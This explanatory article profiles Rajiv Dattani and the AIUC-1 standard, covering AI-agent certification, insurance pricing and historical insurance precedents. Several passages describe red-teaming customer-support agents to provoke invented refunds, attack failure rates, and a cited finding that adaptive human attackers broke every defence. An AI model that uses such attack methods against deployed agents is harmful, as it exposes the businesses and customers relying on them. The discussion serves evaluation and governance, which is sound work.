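# Rajiv Dattani on insurance and standards as a way to govern AI agents

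## Who is Rajiv Dattani, and why did he move from testing AI models to insuring AI agents?

Rajiv Dattani is a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a Californian start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or changing code. Underwriting a risk means judging it, deciding whether to insure it, and setting the price and terms. Before AIUC, Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he advised insurers, and then chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. He argues that insurers, who lose money when things go wrong, can act sooner than legislators to make companies improve AI safety, and with more force than voluntary promises.

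### From McKinsey to METR

Dattani studied philosophy, politics and economics at St Anne's College, Oxford. According to his McKinsey profile, *Rajiv Dattani*, he worked from the firm's London office with insurers, asset managers and private-equity firms, mostly on strategy and mergers. He advised a global insurer on a strategic overhaul and helped a large financial institution improve how it allocates capital. Two of his five listed papers, from 2022 and 2023, deal with where insurers' money comes from, and none of the five titles concerns the pricing of a new technology. This suggests he knew more about how insurers raise and allocate capital than about quantifying unfamiliar risks, which is the skill AIUC sells.

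The last of those papers came out in May 2023. In July 2025, Goldman (2025) described METR as a past job of Dattani's in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, so he probably worked there between those dates.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. While Dattani was there, METR measured, among other things, how well a model could do AI research, including training its own successor. In July 2026, he explained on the interview podcast Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz that METR expressed the result in human hours, the time a person would need for the most complex task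 the model could complete. He argued that as this figure rises to 10, 20 or 40 hours, AI systems come closer to training later systems with less human involvement.

Dattani oversaw METR's operations and led its outside partnerships, according to *Rajiv Dattani*, his METR staff profile. He did not run the tests himself, but worked with AI labs, funders and other evaluators, including the American and British government institutes for AI safety.

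The Pedowitz Group, in its written summary of the podcast, puts him in the chair "deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release". That is wrong. METR evaluated models and published its findings so that companies, governments and the public could make better-informed decisions. It had no power to block a release, and neither did its chief operating officer. (The same summary has "Meter" for METR and misspells the name of AIUC's standard, so its paraphrases of Dattani need some care too.)

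METR did influence developers' safety policies. It prototyped a scheme in which a developer plans stronger safeguards as its models' measured abilities increase. Many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea, but they wrote the policies themselves. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, argued to Goldman that leaving safety to the developers does not work, and that companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments.

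### Why he left

Dattani's main stated reason is speed. According to the Pedowitz Group, he thinks markets usually find and price the risks of a new technology before regulators catch up, and that insurers have the motive and the money to lead that work. He cites Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia, which inspected building materials and the spacing of trees long before such checks became part of building codes. He also says the car insurer Progressive gave a 20% discount to drivers with seatbelts and airbags in the 1950s. Carmakers did not sell airbags until the 1970s, so that example can't be right as stated, though the error may come from the Pedowitz Group's summary.

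He gave a more political reason in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview with him and Kvist on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. (The host, Nathan Labenz, disclosed at the start that he had invested in AIUC.) Dattani described a debate stuck between people who would trust developers' voluntary commitments and people who want strict regulation immediately. He saw insurance as a "neat kind of middle ground". An insurer earns more premiums when its customers grow, so it has a reason to keep its demands reasonable, but it also pays when they fail, so it has a reason not to be lax. He and Kvist call the loop they hope to build on these incentives the "incentive flywheel". Dattani accepts that federal and international rules should come eventually, and thinks the market can lay some of the groundwork in the meantime.

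Testing is still part of Dattani's work, since AIUC tests agents as part of certifying them. He told The Cognitive Revolution that almost every valuable use of AI needs an outside tester, whereas insurance might make sense only for the riskier deployments. AIUC differs from METR in who pays for the tests and what the testers look for. The companies that build agents pay AIUC to certify them, but METR refuses money from AI companies. METR looks for signs that people could lose control of very capable systems, while AIUC's early customers sell customer-support bots and coding tools.

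Dattani believes the same approach would work for data centres and the developers of the underlying models. He starts with the firms that build products on top of those models because, he says, they lack the balance sheets to back large promises on their own. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves open whether a scheme that begins with mistaken refunds can ever extend to the dangers METR was set up to study.

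### What worries him

According to the Pedowitz Group, Dattani said on the podcast that his biggest worry is small errors that compound before anyone catches them, rather than a single catastrophic failure. Banks and payment companies are building AI into their systems, and he fears that a subtle fault could spread through the economy because nobody has detailed enough monitoring to notice it. He considers work on this problem underfunded compared with the attention cybersecurity and biosecurity get.

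Dattani gave some of the grounds for this worry in the earlier interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Citing a study by the accountancy firm EY, he said that large enterprises were losing around a million dollars because of AI, and smaller companies thousands or tens of thousands. By his account, the press picks up the big cases, but companies mostly write off the rest, and insurers may never hear of them. If he is right, small failures are common and go largely unrecorded. This doesn't show that they compound. He predicts that they will but gives no example.

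He also worries about how the public would react to a single bad accident. He compares it to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. He says that accident slowed investment in nuclear energy for decades, and that one major AI incident could similarly stall progress for a generation. This worries him because he wants AI to spread. Asked about a widely shared MIT study which reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, he called the figure good news, saying that pilots are experiments and most experiments should fail.

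### The company

Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC in 2024, according to Preqin's investment database entry *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* and Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job-seekers. The company worked out of public view until 23 July 2025, when Goldman reported its launch in *Fortune*. Its legal name is Caliber Labs PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit.

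Goldman lists three co-founders. Kvist joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business. Dattani, the third, is the only one with a background in both the insurance industry and AI evaluation.

The company launched with $15 million in seed funding. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, led the round through the investment firm NFDG. Other investors included the venture firms Emergence and Terrain, the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. Preqin puts the company's value after the round at about $57 million. Kvist recalled that when GitHub launched its coding assistant, Copilot, customers hesitated to adopt it because they worried about intellectual-property risks, and that Friedman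 then spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance start-up to back. He decided to invest after a 90-minute pitch.

Mann's presence on that list shows how far Dattani had moved from the rules of his old employer, METR, which accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

AIUC has reportedly raised more since then. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, wrote in September 2026 that it "has raised $40 million". Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, drew on an interview with Kvist. He names neither a funding round nor any investors, so the figure could be new money or a total that includes the original $15 million.

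### One invented refund policy

A case involving Air Canada helps introduce the ideas the company works with. According to Why You Should Join, the airline's chatbot told a bereaved traveller that he could buy full-price tickets and apply afterwards for a refund of more than half the cost. No such application existed. A small-claims court ordered Air Canada to pay him, and the case made the news in February 2024.

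That chatbot only produced text in that exchange, so strictly speaking it was not acting as an agent. The airline could still refuse to pay, and it did until the court ruled against it. If the same chatbot had a tool that sends refunds, it would be an agent, and the invented policy would cost the airline money immediately, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checked the accounts.

If the airline wants insurance against this, the underwriter needs to know how often the bot will invent a refund and how much each one will cost. As a made-up example, suppose the bot handles 100,000 conversations a month and invents a refund in one out of every 10,000, and each one costs the airline $600. The expected loss is 10 × $600, or $6,000 a month. The insurer has to charge more than that to cover its own costs and the chance of an unusually bad month. It can also refuse to insure the bot, or exclude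 certain failures from the policy.

The one in 10,000 figure is difficult to estimate. A car insurer would use years of past claims, but AI changes too fast for that. Dattani argues that loss data from the first release of ChatGPT would be actively unhelpful for pricing a current agent. He proposes using red teaming instead, which means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. Testers might play a grieving customer, then an angry one, then a fraudster, and count how often the bot promises money it should not. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers can feed such results into their pricing models as estimates of how frequent and how severe the failures will be. The results have to be adjusted first, because people who are trying to break a chatbot do not behave like its ordinary customers, and the failure rate under attack is not the same as the rate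 in everyday use.

Red teaming shows how a bot fails, and a standard is a written set of best-practice requirements for what its owner should do about it. For the Air Canada problem, one requirement might be a groundedness filter, which is software that checks the bot's answers against the company's real documents. In an audit, someone outside the company checks that it meets the requirements. Dattani stresses the need for both standards and audits, since without an audit any company can claim to comply. The audits for AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, include red teaming, because a company may have a filter that doesn't work. Kvist said that AIUC uses a database of real incidents, such as the one with Air Canada's chatbot, to decide what its auditors should look for.

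An airline without special AI cover would probably turn to its existing insurance, where it could run into silent coverage. This is AI risk that sits inside policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. In the same interview, Kvist called the position in late 2025 ambiguous. A company might have cyber insurance, for instance, without knowing whether it covered a security hole that AI had created. Dattani complained that this suits nobody, because customers cannot tell whether they have cover and insurers carry a risk "that they're not being paid for". Both men expect a repeat of the early 2000s, when insurers and their customers spent years in court over computer-related losses and cyber insurance eventually became a separate product.

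Dattani does not think every AI system should be insurable. He told the podcast in July 2026 that even a 99% pass rate may be too low for an agent that handles sensitive health data or critical infrastructure, because the remaining 1% of failures cost too much. He can accept a buyer who knows that and goes ahead anyway. According to the Pedowitz Group, he objects to risk that nobody has measured or disclosed, which then sits unpriced on a company's balance sheet, or on a government's if it grows large enough.

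## How are insurance, audits and standards supposed to make AI safer?

In July 2025, Kvist, Dattani and Wang set out the theory behind their company in an essay called *Underwriting Superintelligence*. A podcast interview from that November has the same title. The essay's central idea is the incentive flywheel, a loop in which insurers pay for standards and audits because they want fewer claims, and companies comply because they want cheaper cover and more customers. The founders say this loop reduced the dangers of fire, electricity and cars, and that it can make AI safer faster than legislation can. The mechanism is plausible in theory, but the history is more complicated than they describe, and laws also contributed a good deal to those earlier safety improvements.

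### How the loop works

Dattani explained insurance, audits and standards to The Cognitive Revolution, and the airline's refund bot shows how they work together. An insurer that covers the bot has to pay when the bot invents refunds, so it wants to know beforehand how risky the bot is. It uses the standard and the audit to find out which safeguards the airline really has. The insurer then charges more if safeguards are missing, much as a car insurer charges a reckless driver more, which gives the airline a reason to fix what the auditors found. Insurers also have capital to spend on research into better safeguards, which are then added to the standard.

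The loop stops working if any part is missing. Without a standard, an insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so it charges both about the same and the careful one gets no reward for its precautions. Without audits, the insurer has to rely on each company's own account of how careful it is.

Without insurance, the auditor is the weak point. Labenz, the podcast's host, brought up credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Their customers wanted good ratings and could go to a rival agency to get them. Kvist replied that an agency like Moody's had only trust at stake, not money, when its ratings turned out wrong. Dattani said AIUC would earn less if the insurers it works with had large losses.

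Dattani expects the same self-interest to keep the rules neither too strict nor too lax. This works only for losses the insurer would have to pay. Kvist said the most contested part of AIUC-1 was wider harm to society, such as whether an agent could help someone carry out a large cyberattack. A company buying a support bot may not care much about that. AIUC included it anyway because it thought one bad incident could chill the whole industry. That may well have been the right decision, but AIUC's founders had to make it themselves, since their customers weren't asking for it.

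The best AI example of the loop so far is in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Cristian Trout (an AI policy researcher who was then a consultant to AIUC), Dattani and Kvist. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools. Within months, OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises because customers had come to expect them. Smaller vendors bought insurance to match the offer, and had to put in the safeguards their insurers required. So a financial guarantee can spread through the AI market quickly without a law. The article has no figures on whether the tools infringed less copyright afterwards.

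### Fire and electricity

The founders' favourite precedent is the Philadelphia Contributionship, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped set up in 1752. Trout and his co-authors write that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives".

History partly supports this. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*, the company insured a house only after an acceptable written survey and charged more for homes with risky businesses on the premises, such as chemists. After 1769 it refused to insure wooden buildings, which encouraged people to build in brick. These practices amount to a standard, an audit and a premium based on risk. But the company took 17 years to adopt the rule about wood, which is slow for a method promoted mainly for its speed.

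Its rule about trees is more awkward for Dattani's argument. The company stopped insuring houses with shade trees in the early 1780s, because trees could feed a fire and fire equipment couldn't reach above one storey. Some subscribers wanted to keep their trees, so in 1784 they founded a rival insurer, known as the Green Tree, that accepted them. The Contributionship dropped its ban in 1810, according to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline*. Dattani could fairly call this the market correcting a rule that was too strict. But it also matches Labenz's fear about the rating agencies, that customers who disliked a safety requirement would go to a competitor without it. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many fires the trees made worse, and neither history gives a figure.

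In 1795 the Contributionship and other insurers asked the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded areas. The Contributionship had refused to insure such buildings for 26 years by then, but people were evidently still putting them up. An owner could go without insurance, and the house could still set fire to the neighbours'. This supports Dattani's view that insurers can work out a good rule before the government adopts it, but not the claim that Philadelphia managed without regulation. "Solved" is also too strong, since a fire in 1850 destroyed 354 buildings.

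Electrical safety certification is the closest match to what AIUC does. Kvist said that houses with the new electric wiring were burning down around 1900, so insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to write safety standards for electrical products and test whether products met them. The UL mark is still on light bulbs, which shows that insurers can start a certification scheme that lasts more than a century. Neither Kvist nor the article estimates how many fires the scheme prevented.

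### How much did insurers do for road safety?

Trout and his co-authors give a figure only for the car example. They point to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers founded in 1959, "nearly a decade before federal action". They write that its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century.

The 90% figure is right. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the CDC, the American public health agency, gives 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. The dates suggest that insurers caused little of this fall. The table adds Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures from 1960 on. The two sources don't match exactly, so comparisons between them are approximate.

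| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 18 | Start of the CDC's comparison |
| 1960 | 5.1 | IIHS is one year old |
| 1965 | 5.3 | Last year before the federal safety laws |
| 1970 | 4.7 | IIHS has just started its own research |
| 1980 | 3.3 | Federal vehicle and road standards in force |
| 1995 | 1.7 | IIHS issues its first crash test ratings |

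About four-fifths of the fall had happened by 1960. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the institute spent its first decade supporting other people's safety work. It became a research organisation in 1969 under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. So the insurers' institute started before federal action, but the research it is known for came afterwards. The crash ratings came later still, when the death rate was down to 1.7.

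The CDC credits the later improvement mostly to government. Death rates had risen for five years when Congress passed two laws in 1966 that allowed federal standards for vehicles and roads. Carmakers then added safety belts, head rests and shatter-resistant windscreens, and road builders put up guardrails and better lighting. Laws on drink-driving and seatbelts also helped. Its review doesn't mention insurers. A government agency may be inclined to credit government, but the timing fits the CDC's account.

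Airbags are also a poor example of the market acting ahead of the state, because insurers were pushing for regulation. IIHS says it lobbied for decades for a federal airbag requirement, and insurers took their case to the Supreme Court and won. Dattani's story about Progressive's airbag discount doesn't support the point either, since its dates don't work. Liberty Mutual is a better example. In 1956, ten years before the federal laws, the insurer paid for a demonstration "safety car" at Cornell, and carmakers gradually adopted many of the ideas behind it.

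The strongest evidence for Dattani's argument comes from after 1995, and he and his co-authors don't use it. IIHS (2026) estimated that vehicle improvements made in response to its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The researchers compared death rates in cars with good ratings and cars with worse ones, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars with good ratings had never risen. Insurers gave the institute $600 million over the same period.

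IIHS was judging its own programme, and its comparison assumes that cars would not have improved on these tests without the ratings, though some surely would have. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* does try to exclude the effect of federal rules, for example by counting only cars with frontal airbags. If the true figure is half the estimate, the ratings still saved about 24,000 lives at a cost to insurers of $25,000 each, which is very cheap. But even the full estimate comes to only about 1,900 lives a year, a modest number compared with the 41,967 people who died on US roads in 1997.

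IIHS explains that these ratings work because car buyers look at them, so manufacturers design for the tests. This differs from the insurance incentive, where a company improves its product to get a cheaper premium. It resembles AIUC's plan for its certificate, which AIUC hopes large companies will ask to see before they buy an agent. If AI follows the same pattern as cars, published test results could produce most of the safety gains, and insurers would matter mainly because they pay for the tests.

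### Does insurance make companies careless?

The standard objection to this approach is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A reader raised it on the programmers' forum Hacker News when the essay came out, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. "brdd", the user who posted the essay, replied on behalf of its authors that insurers can manage the problem by making customers pay part of each loss (a co-payment) and by requiring audits and standards.

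How well this works depends on the details. In the made-up refund bot example, the bot's invented refunds cost the airline $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year. Suppose a filter that costs $30,000 a year would prevent 90% of those losses, saving $64,800 a year.

- With no insurance, the airline should buy the filter, because it saves more than it costs.
- With full insurance at a fixed premium, the filter saves the airline nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy it.
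- With a 20% co-payment, the filter saves the airline $12,960, which is still less than it costs.
- If the insurer audits the bot and cuts the premium by the full $64,800, the airline should buy the filter again.

In this case the co-payment is too small to matter, so it is the audit that makes the airline careful. But the audit only makes the airline as careful as it was before it bought insurance. Insurance makes the bot safer than it would be without insurance only if the airline was too careless to begin with. The airline may never have worked out what the invented refunds cost, or its passengers may have been bearing the losses.

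Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reached the same conclusion from a review of research on insurance. He has since joined AIUC as a research fellow, but he did the research before that and without its funding. He thinks the leading AI developers take too little care. They are racing each other for a huge market, and competitors get much of the benefit from any safety research they pay for. A big enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it, leaving victims or taxpayers with the rest of the bill. Young companies also tend to ignore rare disasters.

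Trout has companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, but the last two points apply at least as well to AIUC's smaller customers, which one lawsuit could bankrupt. Labenz said many of the AI applications he had seen began as weekend projects and had no protections. If he is right, many developers are careless in ways an insurer could correct.

Cyber insurance is the most relevant recent test, and its record is mixed. Insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires in which customers described their own security. Trout says they have recently improved by scanning customers' systems continuously and agreeing on certain requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity as well as a password). He takes this as evidence that insurers can find lasting safeguards even when the technology keeps changing.

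He also describes a much worse practice, in which some insurers have supplied lawyers after a breach who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. The lawyers do this because a written account of what went wrong could be used to prove negligence. This lowers the risk of a lawsuit but makes it harder for the company to prevent the next breach.

Cyber insurance is still profitable. Trout finds this encouraging because it means insurers don't have to price every AI system accurately. They can base premiums on a company's size, its industry and how widely it uses AI, and higher premiums would then discourage reckless expansion. But a premium that ignores a company's precautions gives it no reason to take any, and Dattani's loop depends on companies having that reason. Insurers can evidently profit without making their customers safer, and Daniel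 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, the sceptics Trout was replying to, expect roughly the same from liability insurers that cover AI.

### Markets first, law later

Dattani argues against starting with regulation because it is slow and likely to get the rules wrong. The 2025 essay criticizes rules written by "bureaucrats without technical expertise". In the article with Trout, he and Kvist argue that broad rules will stifle useful products and that specific ones will soon be out of date. They propose that insurers and auditors, who can change requirements quickly, try them out first. The Pedowitz Group reports that Dattani expects government rules to follow.

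Dattani objected to California's SB 813, even though his company, AIUC, might have gained a role under it. As Labenz described it, the bill would have let AI companies opt in to a standard overseen by a private body and get some protection from liability in return. Dattani said the bill did not force companies to own the risks they create, and warned against "safe harbors" with "too many free passes". This fits the rest of his argument, because a company that nobody can sue has much less to insure against, and its insurer has less reason to check what it is doing.

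It also means his market needs a good deal of law already in place. One Hacker News reader said the plan would work only with large class actions, since companies won't insure against harms they never have to pay for. Trout's example of workplace injuries supports this. American states first made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s. Insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers, which seems to have helped a lot, as injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout says insurance won't govern AI well without help from public policy. He wants clearer liability and more disclosure, and he welcomes California's new law requiring major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government.

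The essay proposes 25 actions across three layers: agents, foundation models (the general-purpose models that agents run on) and data centres. It cites projections that data centres will need $5 trillion of investment by 2030, and that companies will be spending $500 billion on AI. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers would start with risks that might cost millions or tens of millions of dollars and move up to tens of billions as they gain confidence, with the government covering losses too big for the market. For foundation models, Dattani suggested that auditors could check whether developers run the safety tests their own policies promise. For data centres, he said AIUC would have to write a new standard. In November 2025 it had one only for agents.

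Near the top of that ladder, cover was still scarce in January 2026, when Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough of it. If insurers start to exclude AI catastrophes, he expects the biggest AI companies to insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company, as Google and Microsoft already do. A captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent, so it would pay for losses without adding the outside pressure that Dattani's loop depends on. Smaller competitors would have to go without cover or pay very high premiums. Trout would prefer the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, like Franklin's. Each member would pay according to its own risks, and no single company would control the board.

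## How does AIUC-1 certify an agent, and how is the insurance priced?

AIUC-1 is a set of requirements for companies that build or run AI agents. An outside auditor checks that a company meets them, and AIUC attacks the agent to see whether its safeguards work. If the results of both are satisfactory, AIUC issues a certificate that lasts a year. The test results partly substitute for the claims history that insurers lack, but they supply only one of the numbers needed to set a price.

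### What the standard requires

The AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains. The full text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it submitted that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Dattani is one of the submission's four listed contributors.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
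| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to trick the agent with malicious instructions |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before releasing it |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict what the agent can do with its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Have a plan for invented answers that cost customers money |
| Society | 2 | Have guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons |

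Some AIUC-1 requirements call for a safeguard, and others call for a test of that safeguard. For example, one requirement on invented answers is to "appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months." In practice, AIUC is that third party. The two requirements about society are looser. Companies must "implement or document guardrails", so a written description can be enough.

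AIUC's submission uses a refund agent to show how the requirements fit together. The company limits the agent to approved tools, caps the number or size of its transactions, and records each tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't. A report then lists what went wrong, what the company fixed and what risk remains. The same cap on the airline's bot from earlier would limit the damage even if the bot still invented a refund policy.

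Human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplemental control in that example. Several whole requirements are optional too, including flagging risky outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or stop the agent. Two certified agents can therefore have different safeguards, and a buyer has to read the report to find out which safeguards an agent has.

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that this flexibility is deliberate. AIUC spoke to more than 500 people at companies that use AI, and he said they agreed easily on most topics, partly because much of the standard is about disclosure. A hospital and a retailer can then reach different decisions from the same report.

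AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The second-quarter update covered agents' permissions and the security of MCP, a common way to connect agents to outside tools, according to the wiki *AIUC-1* on ai-era.pages.dev.

The July release has two requirements for agents that write code. The first covers passwords and access keys. A company might scan the files its agent generates and block any that contain a key. The second covers security flaws in the code. One suggested check is to confirm that every software package the agent recommends exists, since an attacker could publish malicious code under a name the agent made up. A general rule about "safe outputs" could easily miss these specific problems, which supports Dattani's case for a standard that changes quickly. The next quarterly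 revision was due in October.

### How a company gets certified

The company first chooses which agent to certify. It has a lot of freedom in that choice because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by cybersecurity executive Zeltser.

AIUC then does a gap analysis. It looks at what the company has published about its safeguards and goes through the standard with the company row by row. Kvist said this can take as little as 24 hours and gives both sides an estimate of the work and the price. Labenz guessed that the price runs from five figures into six, and Kvist said that was broadly right.

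Next the company fixes the gaps, with AIUC's help. Dattani said AIUC's largest customer, which has thousands of employees, needed only a few hours of its security team's time. The smallest had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC had to work closely with it to put the safeguards in place.

AIUC then runs its technical tests, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, says the auditor looks at production code, configuration and logs. AIUC reviews the auditor's report and issues the certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a customer-support company that holds the certificate, says four to ten weeks.

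The agent needs new technical tests at least every three months to keep its certificate valid, but the auditor returns only once a year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects the annual audit.

As Schellman stresses, it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant. AIUC, however, helps companies fix their gaps, tests the result and decides whether to certify them.

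AIUC also accredits the auditors, according to Zeltser. When Schellman (2026) became the first AIUC-1 auditor in February, its press release also mentioned accreditation by ANAB, an American accreditation body. That accreditation is for a different standard, ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI internationally. Sensiba's ANAB accreditation is also for ISO 42001. For AIUC-1, Sensiba first held provisional status while it completed a witness audit, in which the accrediting body watches a firm carry out a real audit.

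AIUC wrote in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety". It also said that a vendor's certificate does not show that a bank has set up the product properly in its own systems. For example, a support bot might pass every test and then fail at a bank that connects it to the wrong database. Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with a way to address this, which is to certify individual deployments using the customer's own policies.

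### What the tests have found

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that in the first round of testing, agents sometimes fail up to 25% of the time on certain kinds of attack. He said the failure rate often falls by 90% after the company adds safeguards such as a groundedness filter or content moderation, which would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%.

These are rough figures from an interview, qualified with "up to" and "often", so they don't show how a typical agent performs or how many agents improved this much.

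Certified companies have mostly published how many tests they went through:

- ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.
- UiPath, which makes automation software, reports more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to the ai-era.pages.dev wiki.
- KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of aIQ Capture, an AI platform that the accountancy firm developed.

None of these figures is a pass rate. The number of tests still matters, because a small sample can miss a rare failure. If an agent invents a refund in one out of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, 900 such conversations have about a 91% chance of containing no invented refunds. Attacking the agent helps testers find these failures by provoking them more often.

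Another problem with the 90% fall is that a company that fixes what AIUC found and then passes a similar test may be less safe than its score suggests. Labenz cited a research paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that defences can stop a fixed list of attacks and still fail against people who adapt. He said the human attackers in that study eventually broke every defence. Kvist admitted there was no neat answer. AIUC runs several rounds of testing, adds new attacks each quarter, and stops when customers will no longer pay for more confidence.

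All these results come from AIUC or from companies that paid it for a certificate. They make it plausible that the process fixes real faults, but they are much weaker evidence of how safe a certified agent is.

### From test results to a price

When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that its prices would reflect how safe the tested system is. A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a company's support bot handles 100,000 conversations a year and 1% of them are risky, such as those about refunds. The bot fails in 25% of the risky conversations, and 2% of those failures lead to a $20,000 claim. The table shows the expected loss before and after fixes that cut the failure rate by 90%.

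| | Before fixes | After fixes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 100,000 | 100,000 | Company records |
| Risky conversations (1%) | 1,000 | 1,000 | Estimate from company records |
| Failures (25%, then 2.5%) | 250 | 25 | Red teaming |
| Claims (2% of failures) | 5 | 0.5 | Guess |
| Expected loss at $20,000 a claim | $100,000 | $10,000 | Insurers' experience of similar claims |

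Red teaming measures only the failure rate. For the rest, Dattani says insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a court case, whether or not an AI caused it. That is reasonable for the $20,000 figure, but it doesn't help with the 2%, which depends on how many customers notice the mistake, complain and are owed money. If the true figure is 10%, the expected loss before the fixes is $500,000.

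The failure rate also needs adjusting. If ordinary customers make the bot fail only a tenth as often as testers do, the expected loss is $10,000 before any fixes. In this example, an error in estimating the everyday failure rate from test results could change the expected loss as much as all the safeguards do.

The guesses would gradually improve as real claims came in. If the $100,000 estimate is right, the insurer should expect about five claims a year, and a year without any would be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. But it wouldn't show which guess was wrong, and by then the bot may run on a different model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, predicts that traditional actuarial models will work poorly for this reason.

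Kvist has a good reply to the claim that the risk from agents can't be priced. A hospital or bank that deploys an agent without insurance is already judging that risk, usually with less expertise than an insurer, so the insurer's estimate can be poor and still be better than theirs. That justifies trying to price the risk, but an insurer's estimates also have to be accurate enough for it not to lose money.

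Dattani suggests removing some of the uncertainty with parametric cover, which pays an agreed sum when a defined event happens. His example is a policy that pays $1 million if an AI clearly behaves in a way it wasn't supposed to. The customer gets the money without a long court case, and the insurer knows in advance what each event will cost.

Choosing the event is the difficult part. If the policy in the made-up example paid $20,000 for every failure instead of every claim, the expected loss before the fixes would be $5 million, so the policy would need to name a much rarer and more serious failure. The agreed sum also won't match what each customer loses, so the policy might pay too much or too little.

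### Who pays if the estimate is wrong?

Dattani said in November 2025 that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and underwrites policies for insurers, who supply the capital and pay the claims. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on its policies, so large losses could leave it unpaid.

He prefers this to building up AIUC's own capital because large insurers can spread their risk over many kinds of business, which makes their capital cheaper. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, and that the company would then fail. This gives AIUC a reason to price carefully, but it risks only its income and its business, while the insurers would still have to pay the claims.

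AIUC has said little about who those insurers are. At its launch it offered cover for losses of up to $50 million, backed by what it called "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. A competitor, the Canadian firm Armilla AI, does have a published link to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes the firm as a managing general agent and Lloyd's coverholder, which means it can write policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's.

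The first AIUC-1-backed policy went live in February 2026, when ElevenLabs (2026) announced cover for its voice agents. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with Kvist. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent giving a customer incorrect information. In its announcement, ElevenLabs doesn't name the insurers or give the price, exclusions or maximum payout. AIUC's $50 million launch figure may not apply to this policy.

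It is also unclear how closely the tests match what the policy covers. ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million voice agents, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers agents deployed by its customers. But those agents aren't automatically certified. ElevenLabs says that building on its platform gets them "up to 75% of the way" to certification, and that one customer certified a property-enquiries agent in four weeks. The insurers may therefore be relying on tests of the platform when they cover agents whose instructions and tools AIUC has never tested.

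### Adoption by December 2026

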